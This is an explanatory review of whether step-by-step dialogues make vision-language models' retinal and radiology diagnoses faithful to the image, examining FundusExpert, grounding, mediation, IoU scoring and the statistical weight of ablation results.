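# Does step-by-step dialogue make vision-language diagnoses more faithful to the image?

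## Diagnosis in steps, and what it means for reasoning to be faithful to an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text. In medicine, researchers often train and test such models on visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. For example, a model might take a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, along with a question, and return a diagnosis. Some models give the final answer without writing any reasoning first (direct answering), while others write a chain of thought before answering. A few medical models work toward the diagnosis over several turns of conversation, in roughly the order a clinician might follow.

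For example, a user might give a vision-language model a colour photograph of the retina of a person with diabetes. In the first turn, the user asks where the abnormal regions are, and the model returns the coordinates of two boxes, one around scattered red spots and one around a yellowish patch. Each box marks a region of interest, the part of the image that contains the relevant finding. In the second turn, the user asks what the boxes contain. The model labels the red spots as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the smallest blood vessels) and blot haemorrhages (small bleeds), and the yellowish patch as hard exudate (a fatty deposit from leaking vessels). In the third turn, the user asks for a diagnosis, and the model outputs "moderate non-proliferative diabetic retinopathy".

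That answer fits the findings. On the international severity scale, which Cleland (2023) describes in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, disease with only microaneurysms is mild. Haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots (pale, fluffy patches) raise the grade to moderate. A severe grade requires more, such as over twenty haemorrhages in each of the retina's four quadrants, and disease with new vessel growth is proliferative.

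A conversation like this one, which moves from region to features to diagnosis and keeps the earlier turns in context, is a staged dialogue. Liu and Song (2025), in *Constructing Ophthalmic MLLM for Positioning-diagnosis Collaboration Through Clinical Cognitive Chain Reasoning*, trained a retinal model called FundusExpert on similar dialogues, though theirs can combine the first two steps in one turn. The result reads like a clinician thinking aloud, but it is harder to tell whether the model actually reached its diagnosis that way.

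### How an image becomes part of the text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each turned into a long list of numbers. A picture has to be converted into the same form before the model can use it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to do this, which its authors used in their model LLaVA. An existing vision network *g* computes features from the image *V*, and a trained matrix *W* converts them into visual tokens, *H* = *W* · *g*(*V*), each with as many numbers as a word token. The visual tokens then go into the sequence with the words of the question, where they behave like additional context for the language model, as the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) puts it.

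These tokens are coarse. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that InternVL2.5, the model Liu and Song started from, represents a tile of 448 by 448 pixels with 256 tokens. Each token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) gives the same figure for Qwen2.5-VL and 32 by 32 for the newer Qwen3-VL. A lesion 10 pixels across would fill about an eighth of the area of a 28-pixel token. The vision network can still encode a detail that small, but a slight error in the encoding could lose it. Microaneurysms are 12 to 100 micrometres across, and *Computer aided quantification for retinal lesions* gives about 30 micrometres as the smallest size a retinal photograph can show.

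The model then writes its answer one token at a time. If *Q* is the text of the user's questions so far and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

p(answer | *V*, *Q*) = p(*x*₁ | *V*, *Q*) × p(*x*₂ | *V*, *Q*, *x*₁) × p(*x*₃ | *V*, *Q*, *x*₁, *x*₂) × …

For a conversation, Liu and colleagues join all the turns into one sequence, so each new answer is conditioned on the model's earlier answers as well. By the third turn of the retinal example, the box coordinates and the word "microaneurysms" are part of the text in the context. The model doesn't store these findings separately as evidence, and nothing requires it to use them when it names a disease.

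The image also appears in every term of that product, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A probability can be conditional on the image and still be the same for every image, just as a formula can contain a variable multiplied by zero. Training rewards the model for making the right next word likely, whether or not the prediction depends on the image.

### Three routes to a diagnosis

A vision-language model can reach a diagnosis by three routes. In the first, the image shapes the written findings, and the findings shape the diagnosis. A staged dialogue presents the diagnosis as reached this way. In the second, the image shapes the diagnosis directly, and the model also writes findings that have no effect on it. In the third, the diagnosis comes directly from the wording of the question, and the image has little effect.

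The last of these is an old problem. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, drew a similar diagram for questions about everyday photographs, with one arrow from question to answer, one from image to answer, and a joint path through the model's combined knowledge of both. They cite an early VQA dataset in which answering "tennis" to every question about sport was right about 40% of the time, and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right about 90% of the time. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) points out that a model can likewise learn that certain phrasings nearly always go with "yes" in chest X-ray collections, without locating the finding.

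*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) puts the written reasoning in the middle of the diagram and adds a direct arrow from the model's internal features to the answer. The wording of the first question can also influence the written reasoning. Asking for "the abnormal regions" implies that there are some, and the model may then describe a lesion that the eye doesn't have.

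In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran a model on pairs of images with the same question and copied internal values from one run into the other to find out which tokens carried the visual information. When the task was to name an object, the final position read the information directly from the image tokens. When the task was to say how two objects stood in relation to each other, the information first moved into the tokens of the question. Listing the possible answers in the prompt pushed object naming towards this text route as well. The route therefore varies with the task and the prompt, but the experiment can't show that a model uses its own reasoning, because the text was the user's question and not a written finding. When the researchers blocked the direct route, the models kept up their performance by using the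 text route, so a test that blocks part of a model may reveal what the model could do rather than what it normally does.

### Grounding, mediation and image dependence

Grounding is the link from image to text, and it holds when a written finding matches the visible evidence and depends on it. Mediation is the link from text to answer, and it holds when changing the written findings changes the diagnosis accordingly. Image dependence concerns only the image and the final answer. It is the extent to which the answer changes when the relevant image content changes.

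The algebra for separating these comes from causal mediation analysis, which Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied to the written reasoning of text-only language models in *Making Reasoning Matter*. For retinal diagnosis, let *Y*(*V*, *R*) be the diagnosis a model gives when it has photograph *V* and written findings *R*. Let *V*₀ be the photograph of the diseased eye and *R*₀ the findings the model writes for it, and let *V*₁ and *R*₁ be the photograph and findings for a healthy eye.

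- The direct effect compares *Y*(*V*₀, *R*₀) with *Y*(*V*₁, *R*₀). The photograph changes and the text stays.
- The indirect effect compares *Y*(*V*₀, *R*₀) with *Y*(*V*₀, *R*₁). The text changes and the photograph stays.
- The total effect compares *Y*(*V*₀, *R*₀) with *Y*(*V*₁, *R*₁), where both change.

Image dependence is the total effect, and mediation is the indirect effect. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) studied mediation in *Position, Not Provenance* by editing the reasoning of two medical VLMs. Image dependence is usually measured with a counterfactual image test, in which the experimenter removes, masks or swaps the image while keeping the question fixed, and records whether the answer changes. In a text-only control, a model gets the question without the image, which shows how much it can answer from the wording alone. None of the three comparisons measures grounding, because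 grounding concerns how *R* came from *V*.

Each link can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the photograph shows blot haemorrhages and no exudates, so "moderate" is the right grade.

Grounding fails if the model writes "hard exudates" when the eye has haemorrhages but no exudates, and concludes that the disease is moderate. Everything else may still work. If the haemorrhages were erased from the photograph, the model could stop mentioning exudates and find no disease. If the written finding were changed to "microaneurysms only", the grade could drop to mild. Someone who checks only the diagnosis won't notice the false finding, because exudates and haemorrhages lead to the same grade.

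Mediation fails when a model's diagnosis does not depend on the findings it writes. For example, a model might correctly write "blot haemorrhages" and answer "moderate". When its finding is replaced with "no abnormality" and the photograph is unchanged, the answer is still "moderate". When the haemorrhages are erased from the photograph but the sentence about them stays, the answer falls to "no retinopathy". The diagnosis therefore came straight from the image. It may well be excellent, but a doctor who checks it by reading the findings is checking text the model did not use to reach it.

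Image dependence is harder to break by itself. If the findings change with the image and the diagnosis changes with the findings, then the diagnosis should change with the image, unless the model falls back on a default answer. Suppose the model writes "blot haemorrhages" and answers "moderate", and editing the findings to "microaneurysms only" lowers the answer to "mild". When the experimenter replaces the photograph with a grey rectangle, the model correctly writes that no retinal detail is visible but still answers "moderate", because the question asked for a grade of retinopathy and "moderate" was the most common answer in training. The other two links passed their tests only because nobody tried deleting the findings altogether, so whether a link holds depends partly on which change the experimenter makes.

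In practice, image dependence probably fails more often together with grounding than alone. The model writes findings that usually go with such a question, then correctly derives the diagnosis from them, without using the photograph for either step. An unchanged answer isn't always a fault, though. In an eye with both haemorrhages and exudates, masking one of them should leave the grade at moderate.

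### Scoring the box

One part of grounding looks easy to measure, namely whether the box is in the right place. The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by a predicted and a true region, divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of metrics for medical AI data, gives 0.5 as a common threshold for counting a detection as correct.

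The same error in position lowers this score more for a small box than for a large one. Suppose the true box around a lesion measures 10 by 10 pixels, and the model draws a box of the same size 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 5 by 10, or 50, pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so the IoU is 50/150, about 0.33, and the detection counts as a miss. If the model makes the same 5-pixel error with a 100 by 100 box around the optic disc, the pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye, the boxes share 95 by 100, or 9,500, pixels out of 10,500 covered, and the IoU is about 0.90.

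For two equal boxes of width *w*, a sideways shift of *d* gives an IoU of (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). A threshold of 0.5 allows a shift of up to one third of the width, which is 33 pixels for the disc and 3 for the lesion. A person looking at the small box might not mind an error of a few pixels, as *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) observes. So a low IoU on tiny lesions is weaker evidence than it seems that a model missed them.

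The "true" box can also be unreliable. When three people marked lesions on the same retinal photographs for *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, all three agreed on only 10% of the microaneurysms, compared with 35% of the haemorrhages. Several of the supposed microaneurysms were dust on the camera lens, which appeared at the same coordinates in different patients' photographs. Even a perfect IoU shows only that the model's box matches the "true" one. The model may still write its description without using the box.

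### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

Models can apparently give the right answer far more often than they can locate the evidence for it. *Towards Clinically Interpretable Ophthalmic VQA via Spatially-Grounded Lesion Evidence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, separately from evidence by asking retinal models for an answer, a lesion type and a lesion location. After training on all three, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL got 85.6% of single-choice questions right, but its F1 score for location, which penalises both missed and wrongly named areas, was only 32.0 out of 100.

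Uppaal and colleagues also show that models can reach a correct answer after inventing visual details, or a wrong answer after describing the image accurately. They divide a chain of thought into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. They check only the perception steps against the image. In the retinal dialogue, the first two turns are perception steps and the third is a reasoning step.

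Plausibility is how convincing the reasoning is to a reader, regardless of how the model reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrasted it with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. Their example is a component trained on human-written explanations to produce text about a decision already made. This training favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Staged dialogues differ in that they give the findings before the diagnosis. But this order doesn't show that the findings led to the diagnosis, and here too the model is trained on text that looks right to clinicians.

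Reasoning is faithful to an image when the written findings depend on what the image shows and the diagnosis depends on those findings. The literature uses the word more loosely. Uppaal and colleagues, for example, call a perception step faithful if it describes the image correctly, though a correct description could be a lucky guess. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) sorts them into three families: editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, planting a misleading cue to see whether the reasoning mentions it, and changing the input to see whether the explanation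 mentions the change. That paper's experiments removed single objects from everyday photographs and found that the reasoning sometimes left out an object whose removal had greatly changed the answer.

### Training in stages and prompting in stages

Anyone can prompt an existing model in stages, by questioning it in three turns, without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). Training on staged dialogues changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce boxes, features and diagnoses like those in the examples.

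During training, the third answer follows reference text containing findings that the dataset's makers supplied, but in use it follows what the model itself has just written, including any mistakes.

Training a model on staged dialogues and prompting an unchanged model in stages require different comparisons. If a model diagnoses better after training on staged dialogues, the steps may be helping it at the moment of diagnosis, or the boxes and descriptions may have taught it to pick out small lesions. In the second case, it would do just as well if asked for the disease directly, so distinguishing the two explanations requires asking the trained model the direct question too. When an unchanged model is prompted in stages, training can't explain any difference in its answers, so the difference must come from the extra words in the context.

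## The case that staged dialogues ground the diagnosis

An ophthalmologist reading a retinal photograph finds the lesions, works out their type, location and number, and then names a disease. *Fundus-R1* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a skill that takes years of practice. Researchers who train models on staged dialogues want the models to work in the same order, so that a doctor can check the diagnosis against the findings it came from.

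Liu and Song think most models don't work this way mainly because of the data. Some retinal datasets give a disease grade for the whole photograph and others outline individual lesions, but few images have both kinds of label. A model might learn what microaneurysms look like from one set of photographs and what moderate retinopathy looks like from another, but never learn that the spread of microaneurysms helps determine the grade. They also object to systems that find regions with a separate tool, because the diagnosis then loses its connection to the regions. Their remedy is to label the same photograph with boxes, lesion features and the disease, and to connect these labels in one conversation.

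The way models learn gives this idea some support. In a staged dialogue, the model predicts the name of the disease after text that already lists the findings. If those findings narrow down the disease better than anything the model can extract from the pixels, relying on them is the easiest way to predict the right name. A model trained only on photographs paired with disease names has no such text. Training on the earlier turns also penalises the model for misnaming a lesion, even when its final diagnosis is right. Staged dialogues could therefore strengthen both mediation and grounding, provided the findings in the training text accurately describe the photograph.

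### How Liu and Song made the dialogues

Liu and Song started with about 200,000 retinal photographs from public and private collections, which eye specialists had labelled with diseases and lesions. Few of the photographs had bounding boxes, so the researchers chose five features to mark: the optic disc, the optic cup (the hollow at the disc's centre), hard exudates, microaneurysms and cotton-wool spots. They left out haemorrhages, even though these can raise the grade from mild to moderate.

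For each of the five, the researchers trained a separate nnU-Net, a widely used network that assigns every pixel of a medical image to a category. Each network started with between 291 and 1,070 existing labels. The networks then labelled new photographs, and the researchers added these machine-made labels, or pseudo-labels, to the training set and repeated the process. By the end, pseudo-labels outnumbered the original labels by about six to one for microaneurysms and almost sixteen to one for hard exudates.

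Liu and Song checked the quality of the pseudo-labels by training some networks on them and others on the same number of original labels, then testing all the networks on photographs from a different collection. The pseudo-labels generally worked about as well as the originals, but neither worked well for lesions. For microaneurysms, the pixel-level IoU was 12.4% with the original labels and 15.2% with the second round of pseudo-labels, compared with 66.5% and 71.2% for the optic disc. The networks that supplied most of the lesion boxes probably misplaced or missed many small lesions.

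Liu and Song turned the labelled pixels into boxes with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points lying close together. They set the distance at 160, presumably in pixels. They dropped boxes with an area of 100 pixels or less and kept only the three largest, apparently for each type of lesion. A lone microaneurysm less than 10 pixels across would therefore get no box, while a scattering of them could get one big box. In a sample report from the dataset, one box labelled "microaneurysms" is 128 units wide, almost as wide as the 135-unit box around the optic disc. A real microaneurysm is less than a tenth as wide as the disc. The model learns to mark areas that contain lesions, but three boxes can't show how many lesions there are or how far they spread, which Liu and Song wanted the model to connect with severity.

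Next, GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, turned the disease labels, lesion labels and boxes into prose. The researchers instructed it to write descriptions that a reader could trace to the pixels, and to include implicit diagnostic clues without stating a conclusion. Clinicians reviewed the texts double-blind, and the researchers discarded or regenerated any that failed, but they don't report how many.

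The resulting dataset, FundusGen, contains two kinds of dialogue. The local-to-global kind starts with abnormal regions and ends with a diagnosis, much like the earlier retinal example, but it gives their positions only if the data includes them. The published sample has no coordinates.

The other kind of dialogue starts with a first impression, then looks for evidence. In the sample, the model suggests glaucoma (a disease that damages the optic nerve) and cataract, and the user asks which features may indicate glaucoma. Liu and Song call this verification, but the diagnosis comes before the evidence, so the evidence can't have produced it, and the user asks only for features that support it. Part of the sample answer reads "In such retinal images, thinning of the fiber layer can be seen", which describes glaucoma in general, not this eye. A real check would sometimes lead the model to withdraw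 its first impression, and the sample doesn't show that.

Liu and Song then trained all the weights of InternVL2.5-8B on 300,000 examples from FundusGen to make FundusExpert. Only some of these examples were staged dialogues. The rest were single-turn reports, some with boxes, and short questions such as where the hard exudates are.

### More accurate answers, but weak boxes around lesions

FundusExpert is much more accurate than InternVL2.5-8B, the model it started from. On Fundus-MMBench, Liu and Song's set of multiple-choice questions, it got 69.7% right, compared with 40.6% for InternVL2.5-8B and 41.6% for GPT-4o. They also tested it on the retinal questions in *GMAI-MMBench*, a broad medical benchmark that Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024) built from 284 datasets, manually removing questions that a model could answer without the image. FundusExpert scored 66.7% on those, compared with 36.5%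 for InternVL2.5-8B and 57.4% for GPT-4o.

Every category in Fundus-MMBench also appears in FundusExpert's training data, but about 45% of the disease categories in the GMAI-MMBench questions have no explicit label there. Liu and Song take the improvement on these unlabelled diseases as a sign that the model infers a disease from its features. This is probably their best evidence, since a model that had only memorised which phrases go with which labels shouldn't do well on a disease it had no label for. But a disease without a label may still appear in the training text, which includes image descriptions from ophthalmology textbooks. Most of these diseases have only about five test images each.

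Deng and colleagues later tested FundusExpert for comparison with their own model and also found a large improvement on 1,560 retinal questions from GMAI-MMBench, where it scored 76.9%, compared with 45.2% for InternVL2.5-8B. The gain was smaller on Omni-Fundus, a set of retinal questions from another medical benchmark (78.4% against 68.1%). It was only slight on *FunBench* (2025), whose questions range from recognising the type of image to diagnosing a disease (an F1 score of 48.3 against 46.1).

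These differences correspond to the type of image. FundusExpert learned from colour photographs, which make up about 85% of the images in the GMAI-MMBench questions, 75% in Omni-Fundus and 47% in *FunBench*. Most of the others are cross-sectional scans of the retina. If the training had taught the model to reason from evidence in general, some of that ability should have carried over to the scans. Still, FundusExpert averaged 67.9 over the three tests, well above the 50.2 and 54.7 of two versions of OphthaReason, a retinal reasoning model from *Bridging the Gap in Ophthalmic AI* (2025).

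A right answer doesn't show that FundusExpert found the lesion, so Liu and Song also scored the boxes it drew. The average IoU was 0.738 for the optic disc and 0.632 for the optic cup, but only 0.194 for hard exudates, 0.141 for cotton-wool spots and 0.116 for microaneurysms. InternVL2.5-8B scored 0.077 for the disc and 0.007 for microaneurysms, so the training clearly taught FundusExpert something about location, but its lesion boxes are still far below the usual threshold of 0.5.

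The scores may understate how well the model does, partly because IoU is harsh on small targets. The supplement also defines the score as the overlap between the predicted box and the "ground truth region". If that region is the outline of the lesions, even a well-placed box around scattered dots will score low, because most of the box is healthy retina. A perfect square around a circular disc would score only π/4, or about 0.79, so 0.738 would be close to the maximum. Liu and Song report 98% accuracy on identifying regions, so the model seems much better at naming a marked lesion than at finding one, and a staged diagnosis needs both.

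They also tested written reports. They measured clinical consistency, which is the number of correct matches between a report and the specialists' labels, divided by the number of distinct items in the two together. If the labels list ten findings and the report gets eight of them right but adds two others, it scores 8/12, or 67%. On 200 reports, FundusExpert scored 77.0% and GPT-4o scored 47.6%. GPT-4o also did the matching.

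This measures whether a report is correct, but the published example shows that it reveals little about how the model reached its diagnosis. The prompt is only a request for a detailed description of the photograph. FundusExpert's report opens with the diagnosis, moderate retinopathy with macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), then lists the features. It describes widened, twisting vessels "suggesting the possible presence of microaneurysms". The judge counts this as a match for microaneurysms, although microaneurysms look like small red dots. The judge also marks GPT-4o's report down for leaving out the grade of retinopathy, which wasn't part of the prompt.

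### What the ablations measure

The most direct evidence for staged dialogues comes from two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient of the training data and measure the effect. In one, Liu and Song split the dialogues into independent single-turn examples. In the other, they removed every instruction that involved a marked region and compared the result with a random sample of FundusGen of the same size, so dataset size couldn't explain the difference.

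| Training data | Fundus-MMBench | GMAI-MMBench (retinal) |
|---|---|---|
| All of FundusGen | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Dialogues split into single turns | 67.1% | 63.2% |
| Random sample, as a control | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| Same size, without region data | 65.3% | 59.3% |

Splitting the dialogues lowered scores by 2.6 and 3.5 points, and removing the region data lowered them by 3.6 and 5.4. Liu and Song conclude that a progressive chain improves the model's logical deduction and that region labels improve its spatial understanding.

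But the ablations measure accuracy, not faithfulness. Liu and Song did not edit the written findings to see whether the diagnosis would change accordingly, or hide a lesion to see whether the findings would change. Splitting the dialogues could have lowered the model's accuracy even if they had only taught it to recognise lesions. *CheXthought* (2026) reports more direct tests on chest X-rays, which asked models for a step-by-step interpretation without an image and, separately, blacked out the region relevant to the diagnosis.

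It's also doubtful that the benchmark questions produced a staged dialogue. Liu and Song followed the set-up of VLMEvalKit, a software package for testing vision-language models. Its default prompt contains the question and the options and ends with "Please select the correct answer from the options above." A model can reply to that with a single letter. But the package allows different prompts for particular models, and the prompt in Liu and Song's case studies includes an instruction to select an option "and analyze it". FundusExpert then describes the disc, vessels, macula and pigmentation before it chooses retinitis pigmentosa. This chain of thought takes place in one turn and contains no boxes. If the benchmark scores came from direct answers, they show that training on staged dialogues helps a model even when it doesn't use the stages to answer.

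The answer options can hint at the correct answer. One sample question from Fundus-MMBench offers cataract, macular oedema, "non cataract", retinal detachment and fundus neoplasm (a tumour). Since both "cataract" and "non cataract" are listed, a model could pick one of those two without looking at the photograph and would be right half the time. Liu and Song didn't include a text-only control, which would show how much this matters.

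The differences are also small for the number of questions. Fundus-MMBench has 31 tasks with 20 questions each, or 620 in total, so 2.6 points is about 16 questions. If two models answered separate random sets of 620 questions, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance, would be

√(0.697 × 0.303 / 620 + 0.671 × 0.329 / 620) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points, as large as the difference itself. The retinal part of GMAI-MMBench has 60 categories, most with about five questions. If that makes around 300 in total, the standard error is about 3.9 points, again more than the 3.5-point loss.

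Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, would be fairer. If there were 60 of these, split 38 to 22, the difference would be about twice its standard error and fairly convincing. If there were 160, split 88 to 72, it would be only 1.3 times its standard error. Liu and Song don't report the split. They report that accuracy on 21 rarer or more severe diseases fell from 75.2% to 70.4% without the dialogues, but with about five images per disease, that is a difference of around five questions. All the losses are in the direction they predicted, which gives their claim some support. Repeating the training several times would show how much the scores vary between runs.

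The region ablation has another possible explanation. Some Fundus-MMBench questions require the model to name a marked part of the photograph, and the data that Liu and Song removed included practice at this. The benchmark covers five such structures and lesions. If each is one task, they would make up about 100 questions. The whole 3.6-point loss, about 22 questions, could have come from those, with no change in diagnosis. The 5.4-point loss on GMAI-MMBench is better evidence, because most of its questions are about diagnosing or grading disease.

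In a third ablation, Liu and Song removed the ordinary single-turn reports from the training data, and accuracy fell by 3.3 and 4.5 points against a control of the same size. Judging by these tests, the dialogues' continuity therefore contributed no more to accuracy than the single-turn reports did.

The effect is larger when Liu and Song compare FundusGen with text that GPT-4o wrote from the same disease and feature labels, but without locations or staged instructions. On GMAI-MMBench, a model trained on a tenth of FundusGen did about as well as one trained on all of the comparison data. Liu and Song fit accuracy to the amount of FundusGen data raised to the power 0.068, which means ten times the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.17. By that curve, a tenth of FundusGen gives about 57%, some ten points below the full dataset. The way they prepared the data evidently matters a great deal,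 but splitting the dialogues lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points on the same benchmark, so most of the ten-point gap probably came from something else, such as the boxes or the variety of tasks.

Wang and colleagues used their retinal benchmark, FundusGround, to train models either to give only the answer or to write their evidence first, stating the lesion type and location in the same turn as the answer. On multiple-choice questions, writing the evidence first improved Qwen3-VL-8B from 62.3% to 69.3%, and MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model from Google, gained 26.5 points. These effects are much larger than those in Liu and Song's ablations, and the test format matched the training.

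However, the locations they wrote were again often incomplete or wrong, with F1 scores of only 23.4 for Qwen3-VL and 33.1 for MedGemma. Comparing accuracy when the lesions were correct with accuracy when they were incorrect would help show whether the evidence mattered, but Wang and colleagues give only separate averages. The benefit may also depend on familiar images. Writing the evidence first added 17.1 points for another medical model, Lingshu-7B, on the main test set but only 2.0 on photographs from two other datasets.

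### Findings written by someone who knows the diagnosis

The strongest reason to doubt that staged dialogues teach observation is how researchers create them. In FundusGen, GPT-4o receives the disease label and an instruction to include diagnostic clues before it writes the description, whereas a clinician at the microscope or screen doesn't yet know the diagnosis.

This could teach the model to describe a typical case instead of the image it is given. Suppose GPT-4o tends to write "scattered red spots, typically caused by microvascular rupture" whenever the label is moderate retinopathy, however the spots in that eye are arranged. A model trained on such text can learn to recognise the disease from the photograph as a whole, write the usual description, and then derive the diagnosis from that description. Editing the description might well change the diagnosis, so mediation would hold, even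 though the model had identified the disease before it wrote the findings.

Deng and colleagues tested how faithfully a model explains a known answer from an image. They gave a general model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, retinal photographs with questions and correct answers, and had it write the reasoning freely. Six ophthalmologists rated the results an average of 1.8 out of 5 for visual faithfulness (agreement with the image), and the rate of invented lesions was 54.8%. Their own method first asks a model five times whether each relevant finding is present and keeps the findings it confirms at least three times. Another model then uses ophthalmic references to link those findings to the diagnosis. This raised the rating to 3.9 and lowered the rate of invented lesions to 24.1%. FundusGen should be more faithful than the freely written text, since it used specialists' lesion labels and clinicians reviewed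 it, but nobody has published a similar rating for it.

Deng and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for training on written findings. On new photographs, ophthalmologists rated the reasoning of their model, Fundus-R1, at 3.3 for visual faithfulness, compared with 2.2 for a version trained without reasoning text. The rate of invented lesions was 25.6%, compared with 49.4% for the other version. Better training text seems to make descriptions match the image more closely, although Fundus-R1 also had an additional training stage and an extra reward for sound reasoning.

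The accuracy scores are less reassuring. When Deng and colleagues added reasoning text to ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, disease diagnosis improved from 50.0 to 55.4 on *FunBench* and from 46.4 to 57.7 on Omni-Fundus. But lesion analysis on *FunBench* fell from 20.4 to 18.1, and lesion grading on Omni-Fundus fell from 51.7 to 26.2. If the diagnoses had improved because the model saw the lesions better, the lesion scores should have risen too. The finished Fundus-R1 beat both versions on both lesion tests, scoring 33.9 and 63.4, so the decline isn't permanent. Still, the fine-tuning results show that a model can learn to diagnose better from written reasoning while getting worse at questions about lesions.

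### Other ways to tie the answer to a region

Two other medical systems have the same aim as FundusExpert but rely less on conversation. One is *V2T-CoT*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind FundusGround. A detector finds the relevant part of a scan, and the model then gives that part extra weight while still using the whole image, with a setting between 0 and 1 to control the balance. The model also writes a rationale, which it learned to do from 39,000 examples written by GPT-4 and Gemini. In those examples, too, the answer came before the rationale. A separate language model checked whether the two agreed.

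With both the detector and the rationales, V2T-CoT correctly answered 87.6% of the closed questions in SLAKE, a radiology benchmark, compared with 84.4% with neither. On VQA-RAD, another radiology benchmark, accuracy rose only from 83.8% to 84.9%, and adding just the detector or just the rationales lowered it slightly.

The choice of detector gives stronger evidence that the region affects the answer. V2T-CoT's accuracy on VQA-RAD was 84.9% with the best detector, 83.8% with no detector or rationales, and 77.6% with the weakest detector. If the model ignored the region, a weak detector would be unlikely to lower accuracy that much. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.92 between detection quality and accuracy across five parts of the body, but this is less informative because questions about a part that is hard to locate may also be hard to answer.

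*MedCLM* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) started from lesion boxes that radiologists had drawn on X-rays, CT and MRI scans. For each box, a segmentation model identified the organ that overlapped it most, which gave a simple fact such as "there is a nodule in the lung". A medical vision-language model then used the image and this fact to write a question, an answer and a short rationale. Starting from a radiologist's box gives more reason to think the rationale describes something visible than starting from a diagnosis does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the boxes or organ outlines can carry over into the text.

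Training has three stages of increasing difficulty. In the easy stage, the model gets the image with the box drawn on it and learns to write the rationale. In the medium stage, the box is gone, but training still rewards the model for directing its attention (the weights it gives to different parts of the input) to the area where the box was. In the hard stage, the model trains on the final answers alone.

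The model scored 89.0% on open questions in VQA-RAD after the easy stage and 90.4% after the medium stage. When the training text left out the organ, the score fell to 88.6%. These differences in accuracy are again small, and attention to the right area doesn't prove that the answer depends on that area. The hard stage helped slightly on SLAKE but lowered the scores on VQA-RAD and on PMC-VQA, a third benchmark. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on answers alone may do harm where the images differ from those in training or where the text of a question hints more strongly at its answer. They left the hard stage out of their main results.

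## The case that perception is the limit and steps can compound its errors

A staged dialogue starts with locating lesions, the task these models do worst. FundusExpert's lesion boxes had an average IoU below 0.2, yet the description and diagnosis are supposed to build on them. If the model marks the wrong place or misreads what is there, the false finding stays in its context for the later steps, and the model might have done better to name the disease directly.

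Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that medical models fail mainly at perception, and that a chain of thought can make a perceptual mistake more harmful. These two claims need separate evidence, because a model could perceive poorly and still do no worse when it writes out its reasoning.

### From pixels to words to reasoning

Wu and colleagues divide a chain of thought into three stages. First, the vision network turns the image into visual tokens. Next, the model puts what it has encoded into words (such as "a faint opacity in the left lower lung"), a stage that direct answering skips. Finally, the model reasons from that description to an answer.

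If *D* is the written description and *A* is the answer, along with any reasoning that leads to it, the probability of the whole chain is

p(*D*, *A* | *V*, *Q*) = p(*D* | *V*, *Q*) × p(*A* | *V*, *Q*, *D*)

while a direct answer has probability p(*A* | *V*, *Q*). The trouble is supposed to start with *D*. A faint shadow may leave the visual tokens compatible with several readings, and a direct answer can draw on all of them at once. A description has to settle on some words, which are coarser than the tokens. Once the model has written "the lungs are clear", the third stage tends to continue from there. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention moved from the image to the model's own text as the chain grew longer.

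But *V* also appears in the second factor, so the model could still go back to the image and overrule its description. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) tested how much models use the image later on by deleting the image tokens partway through a chain of thought and letting the model continue. Deleting them early clearly lowered accuracy, but deleting them after about 200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. The test used general questions, such as maths problems with diagrams, not medical scans.

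The models apparently extract the information they use from the image early, but they may still draw on more than the words afterwards. When a model writes "opacity", it also stores internal values for that token, and these can hold visual detail that the word leaves out. Sammani and colleagues deleted the image tokens but left those values in place, so a badly chosen word may not constrain a model's later steps as completely as the three-stage account implies.

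### What a missed region costs

Some invented numbers show why the first look matters so much. Suppose a model finds the right region with probability 0.6. After a hit, it gives the right diagnosis 80% of the time. After a miss, it's right 30% of the time, through luck or hints in the question. Its accuracy is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

If it found the region with probability 0.9, its accuracy would be

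0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

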